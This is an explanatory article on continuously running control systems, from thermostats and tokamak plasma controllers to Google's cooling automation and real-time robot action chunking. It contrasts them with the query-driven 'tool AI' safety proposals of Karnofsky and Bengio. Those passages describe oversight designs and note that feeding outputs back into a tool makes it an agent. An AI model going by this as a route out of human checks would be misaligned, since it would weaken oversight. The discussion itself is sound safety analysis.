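# Continuous real-time operation of robots, control systems and streaming multimodal models

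## What is a query-driven tool, and what does it mean for an AI to run continuously?

Most people know artificial intelligence as a *query-driven* tool, which computes a reply when a person sends a query (a discrete request) and then does nothing until the next one. Other AI systems run continuously. They keep taking in input and producing output or action until somebody stops them, without needing a request for each thing they do. Examples include the controller of a chemical plant, the software that keeps a walking robot upright, a voice assistant that can listen while it talks, and a model that monitors a camera feed and raises an alert when something happens.

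The difference matters for AI safety because one long-standing idea of a safe AI takes the query-driven program as its model.

### The tool that waits for a question

The best-known version of the idea comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than humans. The institute expected such an AI to have a *utility function*, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and to reshape the world to maximise it. The result would therefore depend on choosing the right function. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky declined to recommend the charity, partly because its staff seemed to have overlooked a kind of AI already in everyday use.

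Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. Users can change some settings to see another route, and when they like one they can print it, email it or send it to a phone. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but it doesn't work by trying to maximise any single quantity, so it has no reason to trick anybody to get more of one. LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI risk, similarly defines "tool AI" as AI that its creators use as a tool, in contrast to an agent that acts and seeks goals by itself.

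Google Maps has two properties that are easy to confuse. It computes a route when somebody asks for one, and it shows the result instead of driving the car. Karnofsky emphasized the second and drew from it a test of whether a program reports its best-scoring action or carries it out. The first mostly went unstated, because practically all the software that came to mind in 2012 waited for its user.

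People who worried about powerful AI had good reason to like this picture, because a person can reject the program's answer before it affects anything in the world. People can also correct the program's mistakes. Karnofsky imagined a team switching on an all-powerful AI with a supposedly friendly utility function, after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback and this one would get none until it was too late. With a tool, people can test each answer and correct the program before they ask again. A general AI running as a tool could therefore be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent, and might even help its users work out how to build a safe agent.

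According to LessWrong's entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that a tool AI would run into similar difficulties of specification and safety. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the economics and capabilities of both kinds of system, adds that the more people trust a tool's answers, the less they check them. The answers also have effects when people act on them. Many drivers follow the routes that Google Maps proposes, and this shifts traffic, sometimes for the worse. These objections concern how much safety a person gains by reading the answer first, and they assume that there is a question, an answer, and a pause in which to read it.

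Some critics worried that a tool would have to gather data, and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its existing data as fixed, though it can report that more data would help and suggest how to collect them. Such a tool therefore treats the world as unchanged between the question and the answer.

A prominent recent proposal keeps all of this and makes it stricter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. It has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions, with a probability attached to each answer. The system "remains query-driven, with no persistent internal state" that would track its dealings with the real world. Each query gets a "fresh instance",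 so nothing carries over between queries and identical queries yield the same result. This design is meant to guard against hidden goals. An agent typically keeps a running record of its goals and its progress toward them, and updates that record as observations come in. Bengio and colleagues argue that a misaligned goal is much less able to persist without such a record.

They also say that someone could undo the precaution by feeding the system's own outputs and new observations back into its next query, which would make it an agent. This is close to how a robot works.

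A follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), formally defines a query as a pair (*x*, *y*), where *y* is a statement that is either true or false and *x* is the context. The system, now named the Predictor, returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability of *y* given *x* and its training data. Any agency the larger system needs is in ordinary, inspectable code around the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, that code uses the Predictor again to estimate how likely the release is to cause some specified harm. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a fixed threshold α, compared with withholding it, the code withholds the answer.

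Scientist AI is still a plan. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build it, intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The products will first be used to assess the actions of other AI systems and block those that are too likely to do harm. A program will send Scientist AI the questions, presumably as fast as the other system produces actions, but each check will still be one question with one answer.

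### One second in four running systems

Karnofsky's user could send the chosen route to a phone's navigation application. The map page computed once, on request. The navigation application gets a new position from the satellite receiver about once a second and compares it with the route. The driver still steers, but if they miss a turn, the application works out another route without being asked.

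The positions that feed it form a *stream*, which is input or output that arrives steadily over time, such as sound, video or sensor readings. Following four other systems for one second shows how differently systems can turn a stream into action.

The humblest is a thermostat. Suppose the dial stands at 20 degrees and the device switches the boiler on below 19.5 and off above 20.5. In the second in question a digital thermostat takes a reading, say 19.8, finds it inside the band, and leaves the boiler as it was. One number has come in, and one on-or-off signal has gone out, the same as last time. If the boiler is on, it warms the room, the warmer room changes a later reading, and the process goes round again. Engineers call this repeated cycle of measuring, computing a command, acting and measuring again a *control loop*. One pass of the cycle, when a clock starts it, is a *tick*. The person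 who turned the dial in October chose the target, and the clock has done the rest. (An old mechanical thermostat manages without the clock: a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, until it closes a contact.)

Even this thermostat has a kind of memory. At 19.8 degrees the boiler may be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last. The same reading can therefore go with two different outputs, which Bengio and colleagues rule out for Scientist AI. This doesn't make a thermostat dangerous, and the one fact it stores is far from a record of goals. But control engineers routinely carry some information over from one tick to the next on purpose. Without the band between the two limits, the boiler would switch on and off constantly around 20 degrees.

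A system's *latency* is the time between an event and the system's response to it. How much latency is acceptable depends on what the system controls. A room takes minutes to cool by half a degree, so a thermostat that reacts a minute late still works well.

*Helix*, published in February 2025 by Figure, a robot maker in San Jose, California, describes two neural networks that shared control of a humanoid robot's upper body. The larger, with 7 billion parameters, took in camera images, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command in ordinary language. Seven to nine times a second, it condensed these inputs into a list of numbers in shared memory. The smaller, with 80 million parameters, took in the latest images and positions together with the latest list. It output target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second (200 Hz). Roboticists use the word *policy*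 for a trained function like this, which turns what the robot senses, and any instruction, into the robot's next actions.

The robot's control loop runs at 200 ticks per second, or one every five milliseconds. Each output from the larger network has to serve for about 22 to 29 ticks, so it is always a little out of date. Figure allowed for this in training by feeding the two networks inputs from slightly different moments, with a gap that matched the real difference in latency, so that the policy learned under the same delay it would meet on the robot. The 200 Hz loop triggers each computation of the small network, while the large network runs repeatedly in the background on the newest observation. A command such as "Pick up the ketchup" is one of several inputs.

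Balance needs an even faster loop. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the 2026 successor, in which a third network sends commands to motors throughout the body 1,000 times a second.

Conversation falls between the thermostat and the robot in how quickly it requires a response. People tend to leave only about a fifth of a second between one speaker's turn and the next, so an assistant that takes two seconds to reply seems slow or broken. Sound reaches the assistant as many thousands of measurements a second, which the software groups into short frames. Some recent voice models are *full-duplex*, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. In a typical full-duplex design, the model computes one frame of outgoing sound for every incoming frame. If each frame lasts 80 milliseconds, it does this twelve or thirteen times a second. While the user is talking, most of the outgoing frames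 contain silence, but the model still computes each one. Each incoming frame triggers the next computation, whether it contains speech, a cough or traffic noise.

The last system is a model that monitors a phone camera. Someone has propped the phone beside the stove and asked the model to say when the water boils. The model receives one picture a second, or perhaps two, because pictures take far more computing than short pieces of audio. Each new picture starts a computation that could end in a spoken sentence, but for ten minutes the model says nothing. These computations continue long after the user made the request. A latency of a second or two is acceptable for reporting that water has boiled, but it would be too long for warning that a toddler is reaching towards the pan.

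A system can receive a continuous stream of input and still be query-driven. Many voice assistants collect sound until the speaker seems to have finished, then treat the whole recording as one query. A camera system can store all its footage and compute an answer only when someone asks a question, such as where their keys are.

A *session* is the whole period between switching a continuously running system on and switching it off. A thermostat's session may last for years, and a voice call's for a few minutes. A humanoid robot's session is limited by its battery. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) gives five hours of operation for Figure 03, the current robot from the company Figure. Over five hours, a policy that ticks 200 times a second computes 3.6 million sets of joint targets.

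A Google Maps query starts a computation and specifies what to compute. The computation ends with an answer, which goes to the person who asked, so they can look at it before anything happens. In the four systems above, a clock or the next piece of a stream starts each computation, and the output goes straight to a boiler, a set of motors or a loudspeaker. Does the notion of a tool that acts only when queried apply to such systems, perhaps with the query in some less obvious place? Where it does not apply, what can serve the query's functions?

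## How does a control loop act without being asked?

A thermostat can only switch its boiler on or off. Most industrial controllers adjust something by degrees, such as the opening of a valve or the speed of a pump, but the cycle is much the same. At each tick, the controller compares a sensor reading with the *set point*, the value people have chosen for the measured quantity. It then uses a fixed rule to convert the difference, called the *error*, into a command, which the valve or pump holds until the next command arrives at the next tick. Each command affects later sensor readings, which is why engineers call this *feedback control*.

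People choose the set point and usually the control rule, but these choices don't trigger the loop's computations. If an operator raises the set point at noon, the loop uses the new value at its next scheduled tick.

The simplest rule multiplies the error by a constant, the *gain*. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) describes a loop like this on a tokamak in San Diego. A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped fusion research machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a *plasma*, a very hot, electrically charged gas. Fast particles can set off unwanted waves in the plasma, and a neural network estimates how strong these waves are. The controller then changes the power of the heating beams by *K* × (target − estimate). The user sets the target and tunes the gain *K*.

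Many loops use a longer rule called *PID*, for proportional, integral and derivative. It adds three terms, based on the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the version that a Chinese tokamak uses to hold its plasma at the right height. Each new command is the previous command plus a correction computed from the last three errors, so the controller must store a few numbers from earlier ticks. In simulations, a controller that ignored accumulated error held the plasma well away from its target and never settled within 5 millimetres of it, but the same controller settled in 79 milliseconds when given an accumulated-error term.

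### What a late measurement does

Suppose a pump keeps the water in a tank at a marked level. Let *x* be the error, the number of centimetres by which the water stands above the mark. At every tick the pump removes *K* times the measured error, or adds water if the measured error is negative:

*x*(next) = *x*(now) − *K* × (measured error)

If *K* = 1.2 and the water starts 1 cm too high, a pump acting on fresh measurements removes 1.2 cm and leaves the water 0.2 cm too low. It then adds 0.24 cm, which leaves the water 0.04 cm too high. The pump overcorrects by a fifth each time, but after these two corrections the error is too small to matter.

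Suppose each measurement now reaches the controller one tick late. The water has been 1 cm too high for a while, so the first command is the same as before and the error goes to −0.2 cm. At the next tick, the controller still has the old reading of 1 cm, so the pump removes another 1.2 cm and the error goes to −1.4 cm. The reading of −0.2 cm arrives at the following tick, and the pump adds only 0.24 cm, which brings the error to −1.16 cm. When the reading of −1.4 cm arrives, the pump adds 1.68 cm and the water ends up 0.52 cm too high. The next reading is −1.16 cm, so the pump adds still more water.

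| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh measurement, *K* = 1.2 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One tick old, *K* = 1.2 | 1 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 |
| One tick old, *K* = 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The tank, set point and rule are the same in the first two rows. Delay alone makes the stable loop unstable, because each command corrects an error that an earlier command has already changed.

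With fresh measurements, each tick multiplies the error by 1 − *K*, so the error dies out for any gain *K* between 0 and 2. With measurements one tick old, the error at tick *n* + 1 is *x*(*n*) − *K* × *x*(*n* − 1). Substituting *x*(*n*) = *r*ⁿ gives *r*² − *r* + *K* = 0, whose two solutions have the product *K*. When *K* is above ¼, the solutions are complex numbers of equal size, so each has size √*K*, and the swings of the water grow or shrink by that factor at every tick. They shrink only if *K* is below 1, so one tick of delay halves the range of gains that work. For *K* = 1.2 the factor is about 1.095, and the swings grow by nearly 10% a tick.

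Engineers can lower the gain, as in the last row of the table, and accept a gentler response. They can also shorten the tick or design the controller around the delay, as Figure did with its humanoid. The tank is an easy case, though, because its water level stays the same when the pump is off.

### Shaping a plasma 10,000 times a second

Physicists like to stretch a tokamak's plasma vertically because a tall plasma keeps its heat better. But in a tall plasma, any slight drift up or down grows exponentially, and the resulting forces can damage the machine. On the EXL-50U tokamak, 38% of the 251 discharges (single runs of the machine) in one recent series ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, and Xing and colleagues attribute 77% of those losses to vertical drift. In the simulated tokamak of *Praxist* (2026), an uncontrolled drift doubles in about 1.5 milliseconds, or three ticks of the controller,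 so a person, who needs seconds to respond, is far too slow to help.

Tokamaks usually control their plasma with a collection of PID controllers, one for each quantity, together with software that works out the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing the whole collection with one neural network. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained the network by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward measured how close the plasma came to a chosen shape, position and electric current. Training took one to three days in a simulator, usually with 5,000 copies running in parallel. The team then ran the network on the Swiss centre's tokamak, TCV, without further tuning.

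On TCV the network took in readings from 34 wire loops and 38 magnetic probes, the currents in 19 control coils, and the targets for that instant, and computed new voltages for all 19 coils every 100 microseconds (10 kHz). Signal processing and logging took half of each cycle, which left 50 microseconds for the network and limited it to about 266,000 parameters. The smaller of the two networks in Figure's first Helix system has 300 times as many.

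The training simulator also included the lags of TCV's sensors and power supplies. At each step the network received the observation from the previous step, so its readings were late, like those from the tank.

A traditional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset moment, less than a tenth of a second into the discharge. Over the main test, the plasma's outline was an average of 0.75 cm from its target, against a goal of 2 cm. The same method produced a plasma nearly twice as tall as it was wide, and in another experiment held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

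Degrave and colleagues compiled the targets into the program as a timetable before the discharge began, so nobody could change them while the network was running. They note that later versions could easily accept new targets mid-discharge. They also warn that their training doesn't guarantee against a sudden loss of the plasma, and advise a simpler fallback controller for machines that couldn't tolerate one.

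Unlike a PID controller, this network carries nothing over from one tick to the next, and the same readings and targets always produce the same voltages. Bengio and colleagues want similar properties for Scientist AI. The system on TCV was still continuous, and the loop as a whole had memory, because the plasma and coils carried the effects of each command into the next reading.

Since 2022, other groups have tested learned controllers on other tokamaks. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports a network that took over shape control mid-discharge on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego and issued a command every 250 microseconds. The team first tried it at the end of discharges, to avoid disturbing other scientists' experiments, and extended its time in control from half a second to three seconds,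 longer than in training. The network kept the centre of the plasma in place, but the heating was stronger than in the discharge it had trained on, and the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Controllers with a revised training method later kept the shape within 1.5 cm of the target. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports an experimental demonstration on another tokamak, MAST Upgrade.

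Learned control has not outperformed conventional control in every respect. On EXL-50U, a learned controller held the plasma's height in more than ten discharges, with typical errors of 1 to 5 millimetres. It was about as accurate as PID and used less voltage. In simulation, the learned controller alone had about twice PID's accumulated tracking error, and it outperformed PID only after Xing and colleagues added an accumulated-error term, which PID already has. In the discharges, they let it act only during preset windows, such as from 550 to 750 milliseconds in one discharge, after which the ordinary controller took over again.

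The DIII-D loop that damps waves with one multiplication is part of a larger framework called PACMAN, which combines several learned models. A typical cycle takes about 20 milliseconds, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). In each cycle, PACMAN gathers measurements, runs the models, computes commands, and checks them against fixed limits. One model estimates the probability of a tearing mode, an instability that degrades the plasma. The controller uses this forecast as its error signal, so it can act before the instability starts. When the probability passes 10%, it turns one of the machine's microwave heaters towards the place where the instability would form. Above 20%, it turns a second heater there too. In one experiment the model predicted the instability about 200 milliseconds ahead, whereas conventional controllers detect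 it only after it has started.

Doing nothing can be riskier for a control loop than for a tool that answers questions. In PACMAN, if an essential measurement fails, the affected controller computes no command. If two controllers issue conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators. The code around Bengio and colleagues' Predictor has a similar safe default of withholding the answer, which leaves the person roughly where they were before they asked. But a plasma keeps changing when the commands stop, and Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. They suggest that future versions could shut the plasma down in a controlled way instead.

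In *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, Hale (2026) reports that people still set the goals before a discharge and examine the results afterwards. In one experiment, the system steered six microwave heaters at once towards the researchers' goals. Co-lead author Hiro Farre Kaga said that when the researchers looked at the data after the discharge, the system had done what they hoped.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

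A tokamak needs control too quickly for a person to ask for each action. Speed doesn't explain why Google automated the cooling of its data centres, where temperatures change slowly and a person could carry out each change.

Servers produce heat, and pumps, chillers and cooling towers carry it away. This equipment has many possible settings, and the best ones depend on the weather and on how the machines affect each other. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness, which is the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not push the plant outside its limits. The system recommended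 settings, and operators vetted them and carried them out. In a live data centre, the energy used for cooling fell by 40%.

Like Google Maps, this was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because somebody looked at its proposal before anything moved. The operators also learned from it, for example that spreading the cooling load over more equipment could save energy. But they told DeepMind that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

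*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that collected a snapshot from the sensors every five minutes. Its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system then chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfied the safety limits and sent it directly to the plant. Energy savings, measured against the plant's past performance, grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later.

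That is less than the 40% of 2016, but the two figures come from different tests, and DeepMind had confined the new system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. The system discarded any action in which it had low confidence. It checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checked it against its own limits. If the AI still broke a safety limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return smoothly to its ordinary rules.

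DeepMind later published the details of a similar algorithm in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on a university's cooling plant and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the algorithm took in 50 measurements and had one minute to reach a decision. It generated about 100,000 permissible combinations of 12 settings and rejected those likely to break a limit on the plant's later conditions, such as temperatures and flows. It then usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use after a penalty for uncertainty, but occasionally favoured a more uncertain one to learn from the result. The researchers alternated days between this system and the conventional controller for three months at each site, and measured energy savings of 9% and 13%.

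Most of the 12 settings were set points. A chiller, for instance, has its own feedback loop that holds its water at a given temperature, and the learned system chose that temperature. The slow loop had thus taken over the one choice that people make in an ordinary control loop, and people instead chose the objective (less energy) and the limits.

There is still little evidence from outside Google's own buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on these two experiments, and notes that they are far from a broad rollout. It leaves out the data centres because it would need a public primary source showing that their controller uses reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind staff, call the data-centre algorithm similar to the one in the experiments. Whether or not it used reinforcement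 learning, the 2018 data-centre system was a control loop.

Google first sent a program's recommended settings to plant operators, then, between 2016 and 2018, began applying them directly to the plant. Both versions predicted the effects of possible settings and picked the best, but the later one ran every five minutes whether or not anybody wanted a recommendation. By Karnofsky's test, the program was no longer a tool, although its way of choosing had barely changed.

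The old rule-based controllers had made the same choices repeatedly, so networks trained on their records often ignored the settings when predicting energy use. Luo and colleagues got better training data by letting their system act, and they retrained it every day on the results.

An operator who receives a recommendation only has to recognise a bad one, but before a loop can act on its own, somebody has to write down everything that would make an action bad. Building managers found it easy to tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but very hard to list all the rules beforehand. The two buildings ended up with 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, and at times the limits on actions conflicted and ruled out every possible action.

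## How does a robot turn one instruction into hours of movement?

The control loops that hold a plasma in place or cool a building get their goals as numbers, such as a height or a temperature. An instruction like "clear the table" is hard to express in numbers, so robotics laboratories have turned to *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which accept the goal as an ordinary sentence.

A VLA usually starts as a model trained on pictures and text, much of it from the internet. Its developers then train it to imitate the movements in recordings of robots at work, often with a person steering. In each computation, the model takes in the latest camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, and the instruction, and produces an *action chunk*, a short sequence of future actions. A chunk might contain 50 successive sets of joint positions covering one second of movement.

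The instruction goes into every one of these computations. If somebody types "fold the towels" at nine o'clock, the software attaches those words to the images from nine, from five past nine and from noon. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, write such a policy as π(**A**ₜ | **o**ₜ), where **A**ₜ is the chunk and **o**ₜ is the observation at time *t*. Nothing earlier enters the formula. A basic VLA can do without a count of the towels it has folded because the pile on the table shows how far the work has got, much as the plasma carried the effects of earlier commands for the network on the TCV tokamak. (This fails for a job that leaves no visible trace, such as pressing a button exactly three times.)

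One sentence can therefore drive a robot for as long as the software keeps attaching it to the model's input. Timing is the harder problem, because the world keeps changing while the model computes.

### Pausing to compute, or computing on the move

Many robot arms run at 50 Hz and so need a new action every 20 milliseconds, but large models take longer than that to run. Black and colleagues report that π0, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, takes 46 milliseconds on a powerful consumer graphics card to process its images and text, before it starts computing actions. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, took 321 milliseconds per computation even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. Producing many actions at once spreads this computing time over many ticks. It also keeps the movement consistent, since all the actions in a chunk belong to the same plan.

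A chunk contains *H* actions, and the robot executes *s* of them, often about half, before it switches to a newer chunk. The controller's period, Δ*t*, is the time between ticks, which is 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz. One computation takes time δ, including any time on the network. Dividing δ by Δ*t* and rounding down gives *d*, the delay in whole ticks. At this rate, if δ is 80 milliseconds, *d* is 4.

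In the simplest scheme, called *synchronous*, the robot executes *s* actions, stops, sends a new observation, waits for the next chunk and then continues. The stops waste time. They also mean that the model has to control an arm that halts every half second or so, which its training on smooth recordings never covered.

In *asynchronous* execution, the software starts the next computation while the robot is still working through the old chunk, so an action is ready at every tick. This removes the stops, but the chunks may no longer fit together. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over a box, and the new one, computed from a slightly later image, takes it underneath. Either path works, but switching between them halfway makes the arm jerk violently. Some earlier systems averaged overlapping chunks, which softens the jerk, but the average of a path over the box and a path under it may well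 run into the box.

### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' remedy, *real-time chunking*, makes each new chunk continue the old one. It relies on *flow matching*, which many VLAs use to generate actions. A flow-matching policy starts with a chunk of random numbers and moves them towards a plausible movement in small steps, typically ten. At each step, a neural network computes which way to move the numbers. Image generators often work in a similar way, and they can fill in a missing part of a photograph so that it matches the rest. Real-time chunking fills in the missing part of a new chunk in the same way.

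Take a chunk of 16 actions, a delay of 4 ticks, and a robot that executes 5 actions between computations.

1. At every tick, the controller hands over the latest observation and collects the next action from the current chunk. A separate program counts the actions executed since the last computation began. When the count reaches a set minimum, the program starts a new computation from the newest observation.
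2. The program forecasts how long the computation will take from a record of recent delays. It expects 4 ticks, so the robot will certainly execute the next 4 actions of the old chunk before the new one is ready. The program freezes these.
3. The old chunk has 7 further actions that overlap with the new chunk, and there is still time to change them. The program treats them as suggestions, with less and less weight the further they lie in the future.
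4. The last 5 actions of the new chunk reach beyond the end of the old one, so the policy generates them freely.
5. At each of the small steps from random numbers to movement, the program estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one, and nudges the numbers towards agreement in proportion to the weights.

If *i* numbers the actions of the new chunk from 0, the weight is 1 when *i* is below *d*, and 0 from *i* = *H* − *s* onwards. In between it is

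*W*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ (e^*c*ᵢ − 1) / (e − 1), with *c*ᵢ = (*H* − *s* − *i*) / (*H* − *s* − *d* + 1).

In the example, the first suggested action gets a weight of 0.71, the fourth 0.19 and the seventh 0.01. Black and colleagues found that freezing only the first few actions was often not enough, especially with a short delay, because the new chunk could still switch to another plan just after the frozen part. The decreasing weights keep the new chunk on the old plan unless the new observation strongly favors a different one.

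The method needs no retraining. Black and colleagues tested it in 12 fast-moving simulated tasks and in 6 tasks on a real two-armed robot, including lighting a match. It kept working when the delay exceeded 300 milliseconds, more than 30% of the time a chunk covered. It also let the robot complete the same movement 20% faster than when the robot stopped to compute.

The robot automatically starts computing the next chunk of movement after it has executed a set number of actions. At two computations a second, it would run 57,600 in an eight-hour day, all with the same instruction as input.

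### How long a surprise has to wait

A robot can move smoothly without reacting quickly. Suppose an arm runs at 50 Hz, each computation takes 80 milliseconds, and the software starts a new one every 25 steps, or every half second. The 80-millisecond delay is realistic, since Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, gives that figure for its Xiaomi-Robotics-0 model on a consumer graphics card, according to IT之家's *小米机器人“双线突破* (2026).

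A robot arm is reaching for a cup when someone knocks the cup sideways. The robot starts a new computation every 500 milliseconds, each using a new image and taking 80 milliseconds. If the cup moves just before a computation starts, the arm changes course 80 milliseconds later. If the cup moves just after the image is sent, that computation uses the old position, and the arm keeps moving towards the wrong place for up to 580 milliseconds. At half a metre per second, it travels 29 centimetres in that time. The cup is equally likely to be knocked at any moment in the cycle, so the average delay is 330 milliseconds.

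*FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a general rule for reaction time, the interval between a sudden event and the robot's response. If the robot computes while moving, its reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between δ and δ + *s*Δ*t*, so the average is δ + ½*s*Δ*t*. With δ = 80 milliseconds and *s*Δ*t* = 25 × 20 = 500 milliseconds, this gives the same minimum, average and maximum of 80, 330 and 580 milliseconds. If the robot pauses to compute, each pause adds δ to the gap between computations, so its reaction time ranges from δ to 2δ + *s*Δ*t*.

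| Robot at 50 Hz, 80 ms per computation | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses to compute, every 25 steps | 80 ms | 370 ms | 660 ms |
| Computes while moving, every 25 steps | 80 ms | 330 ms | 580 ms |
| Computes while moving, every 4 steps | 80 ms | 120 ms | 160 ms |

Removing the pauses shortens the average reaction time by only 40 milliseconds, half the computing time. Computing more often shortens it far more. Here the robot can start a new computation no more often than every four steps, because each one has to finish before the next starts. At that rate the graphics card is always busy, and each new chunk can make the robot switch plans halfway through a movement. Slow reactions matter even when nobody gets in the way, since a late correction can make a control loop unstable, as in the water tank example.

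FASTER, a method from Lu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Hong Kong, shortens the wait by finishing the first action before the rest. Ordinary flow matching refines every action in the chunk over the same number of small steps, so the first action isn't ready until the last one is. But the next few actions are easier to predict than those a second away, because the arm can't move far from its current position so soon. When the team fine-tuned a VLA called π0.5 on tasks such as picking up a drink and folding a towel, roughly the first ten actions settled close to their final values within a few steps. FASTER therefore finishes the first action in one step instead of ten and sends it to the robot immediately, while the model continues to refine the later ones. The team demonstrated this with a robot playing table tennis.

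The tenfold saving applies to the small steps. It does not reduce the time a model needs to read in its images, which was 46 milliseconds for π0, or any wait for the next computation to begin. FASTER shortens that wait separately by ending each computation early so the next can start sooner.

### Correcting an old plan

Real-time chunking makes a new chunk fit the old one, but both still depend on images that are out of date by the time the robot moves. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, May 2026) compares real-time chunking with three later methods, using the same software and underlying policies for all four.

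One method keeps the idea of real-time chunking but moves the work into training. Developers simulate delays and show the network the actions the robot has already committed to, and the network learns to continue them. This adds no computing time when the robot runs. VLASH uses the committed actions to calculate where the arm will be when the computation ends, and gives the policy that position instead of the present one, but the camera image is still the old one. The last method, A2C2, leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small network that runs at every tick. The small network uses the newest observation to add a correction to the old chunk's action for that tick.

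In ten simulated physics tasks with chunks of 16 actions, A2C2 still succeeded in more than 90% of attempts with a delay of 8 ticks, which is 160 milliseconds at 50 Hz. Switching chunks without correction succeeded in fewer than 40%. With chunks of 30 actions and long delays, the original real-time chunking was barely better than no correction.

Agouzoul then tried 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm, using a small VLA whose chunks contain 50 actions. The success rates are approximate.

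| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 ticks |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking, original | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking, learned in training | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained for delays up to 8 or 16 ticks | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A delay of 20 ticks is plausible, since the uncorrected model took 405 milliseconds per chunk on an older graphics card, or about 20 ticks at 50 Hz. But VLASH had an unfair advantage in this test, because the software gave it the arm's true future positions from recorded demonstrations, which no real robot could have. In the physics tasks, training VLASH for long delays also lowered its success at short ones by nearly ten percentage points, so its users need to know roughly how late the actions will be.

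These results are in tension with Black and colleagues' description of real-time chunking as uniquely robust to delay, partly because they published before the rival methods existed. According to Agouzoul, earlier studies also mostly tested delays of up to 4 ticks, where the original method does well. However, Black and colleagues had a real robot light matches at delays above 300 milliseconds, whereas the comparison was entirely in simulation. The small correcting network performed best at most delays in both sets of simulated tasks, so using a new observation at every tick seems to help more than improving how chunks join. In the robot-arm tasks, though, the corrections raised the total computation per chunk by three quarters.

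How late the actions arrive also depends on where the model runs. Agouzoul's estimates for π0 range from 3 milliseconds on a data-centre processor beside the robot to 273 milliseconds on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. These theoretical estimates look optimistic, because they put the whole computation at 31 milliseconds on a graphics card where Black and colleagues report 46 milliseconds for reading alone.

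### Three speeds in one humanoid

A2C2 adds its fast network to a finished model. Figure built its humanoid around the same split between slow and fast networks. In January 2026 it went from two networks in the first Helix system to three in Helix 02, which controls the whole body, including the legs. Each network runs at its own rate.

The slowest system, System 2, handles language and goals. It interprets the scene and puts behaviours such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" in order. It passes on a list of numbers that doesn't include footsteps or joint angles.

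System 1 still runs at 200 Hz, but it now sets targets for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. Its new inputs are images from cameras in the palms and readings from fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams.

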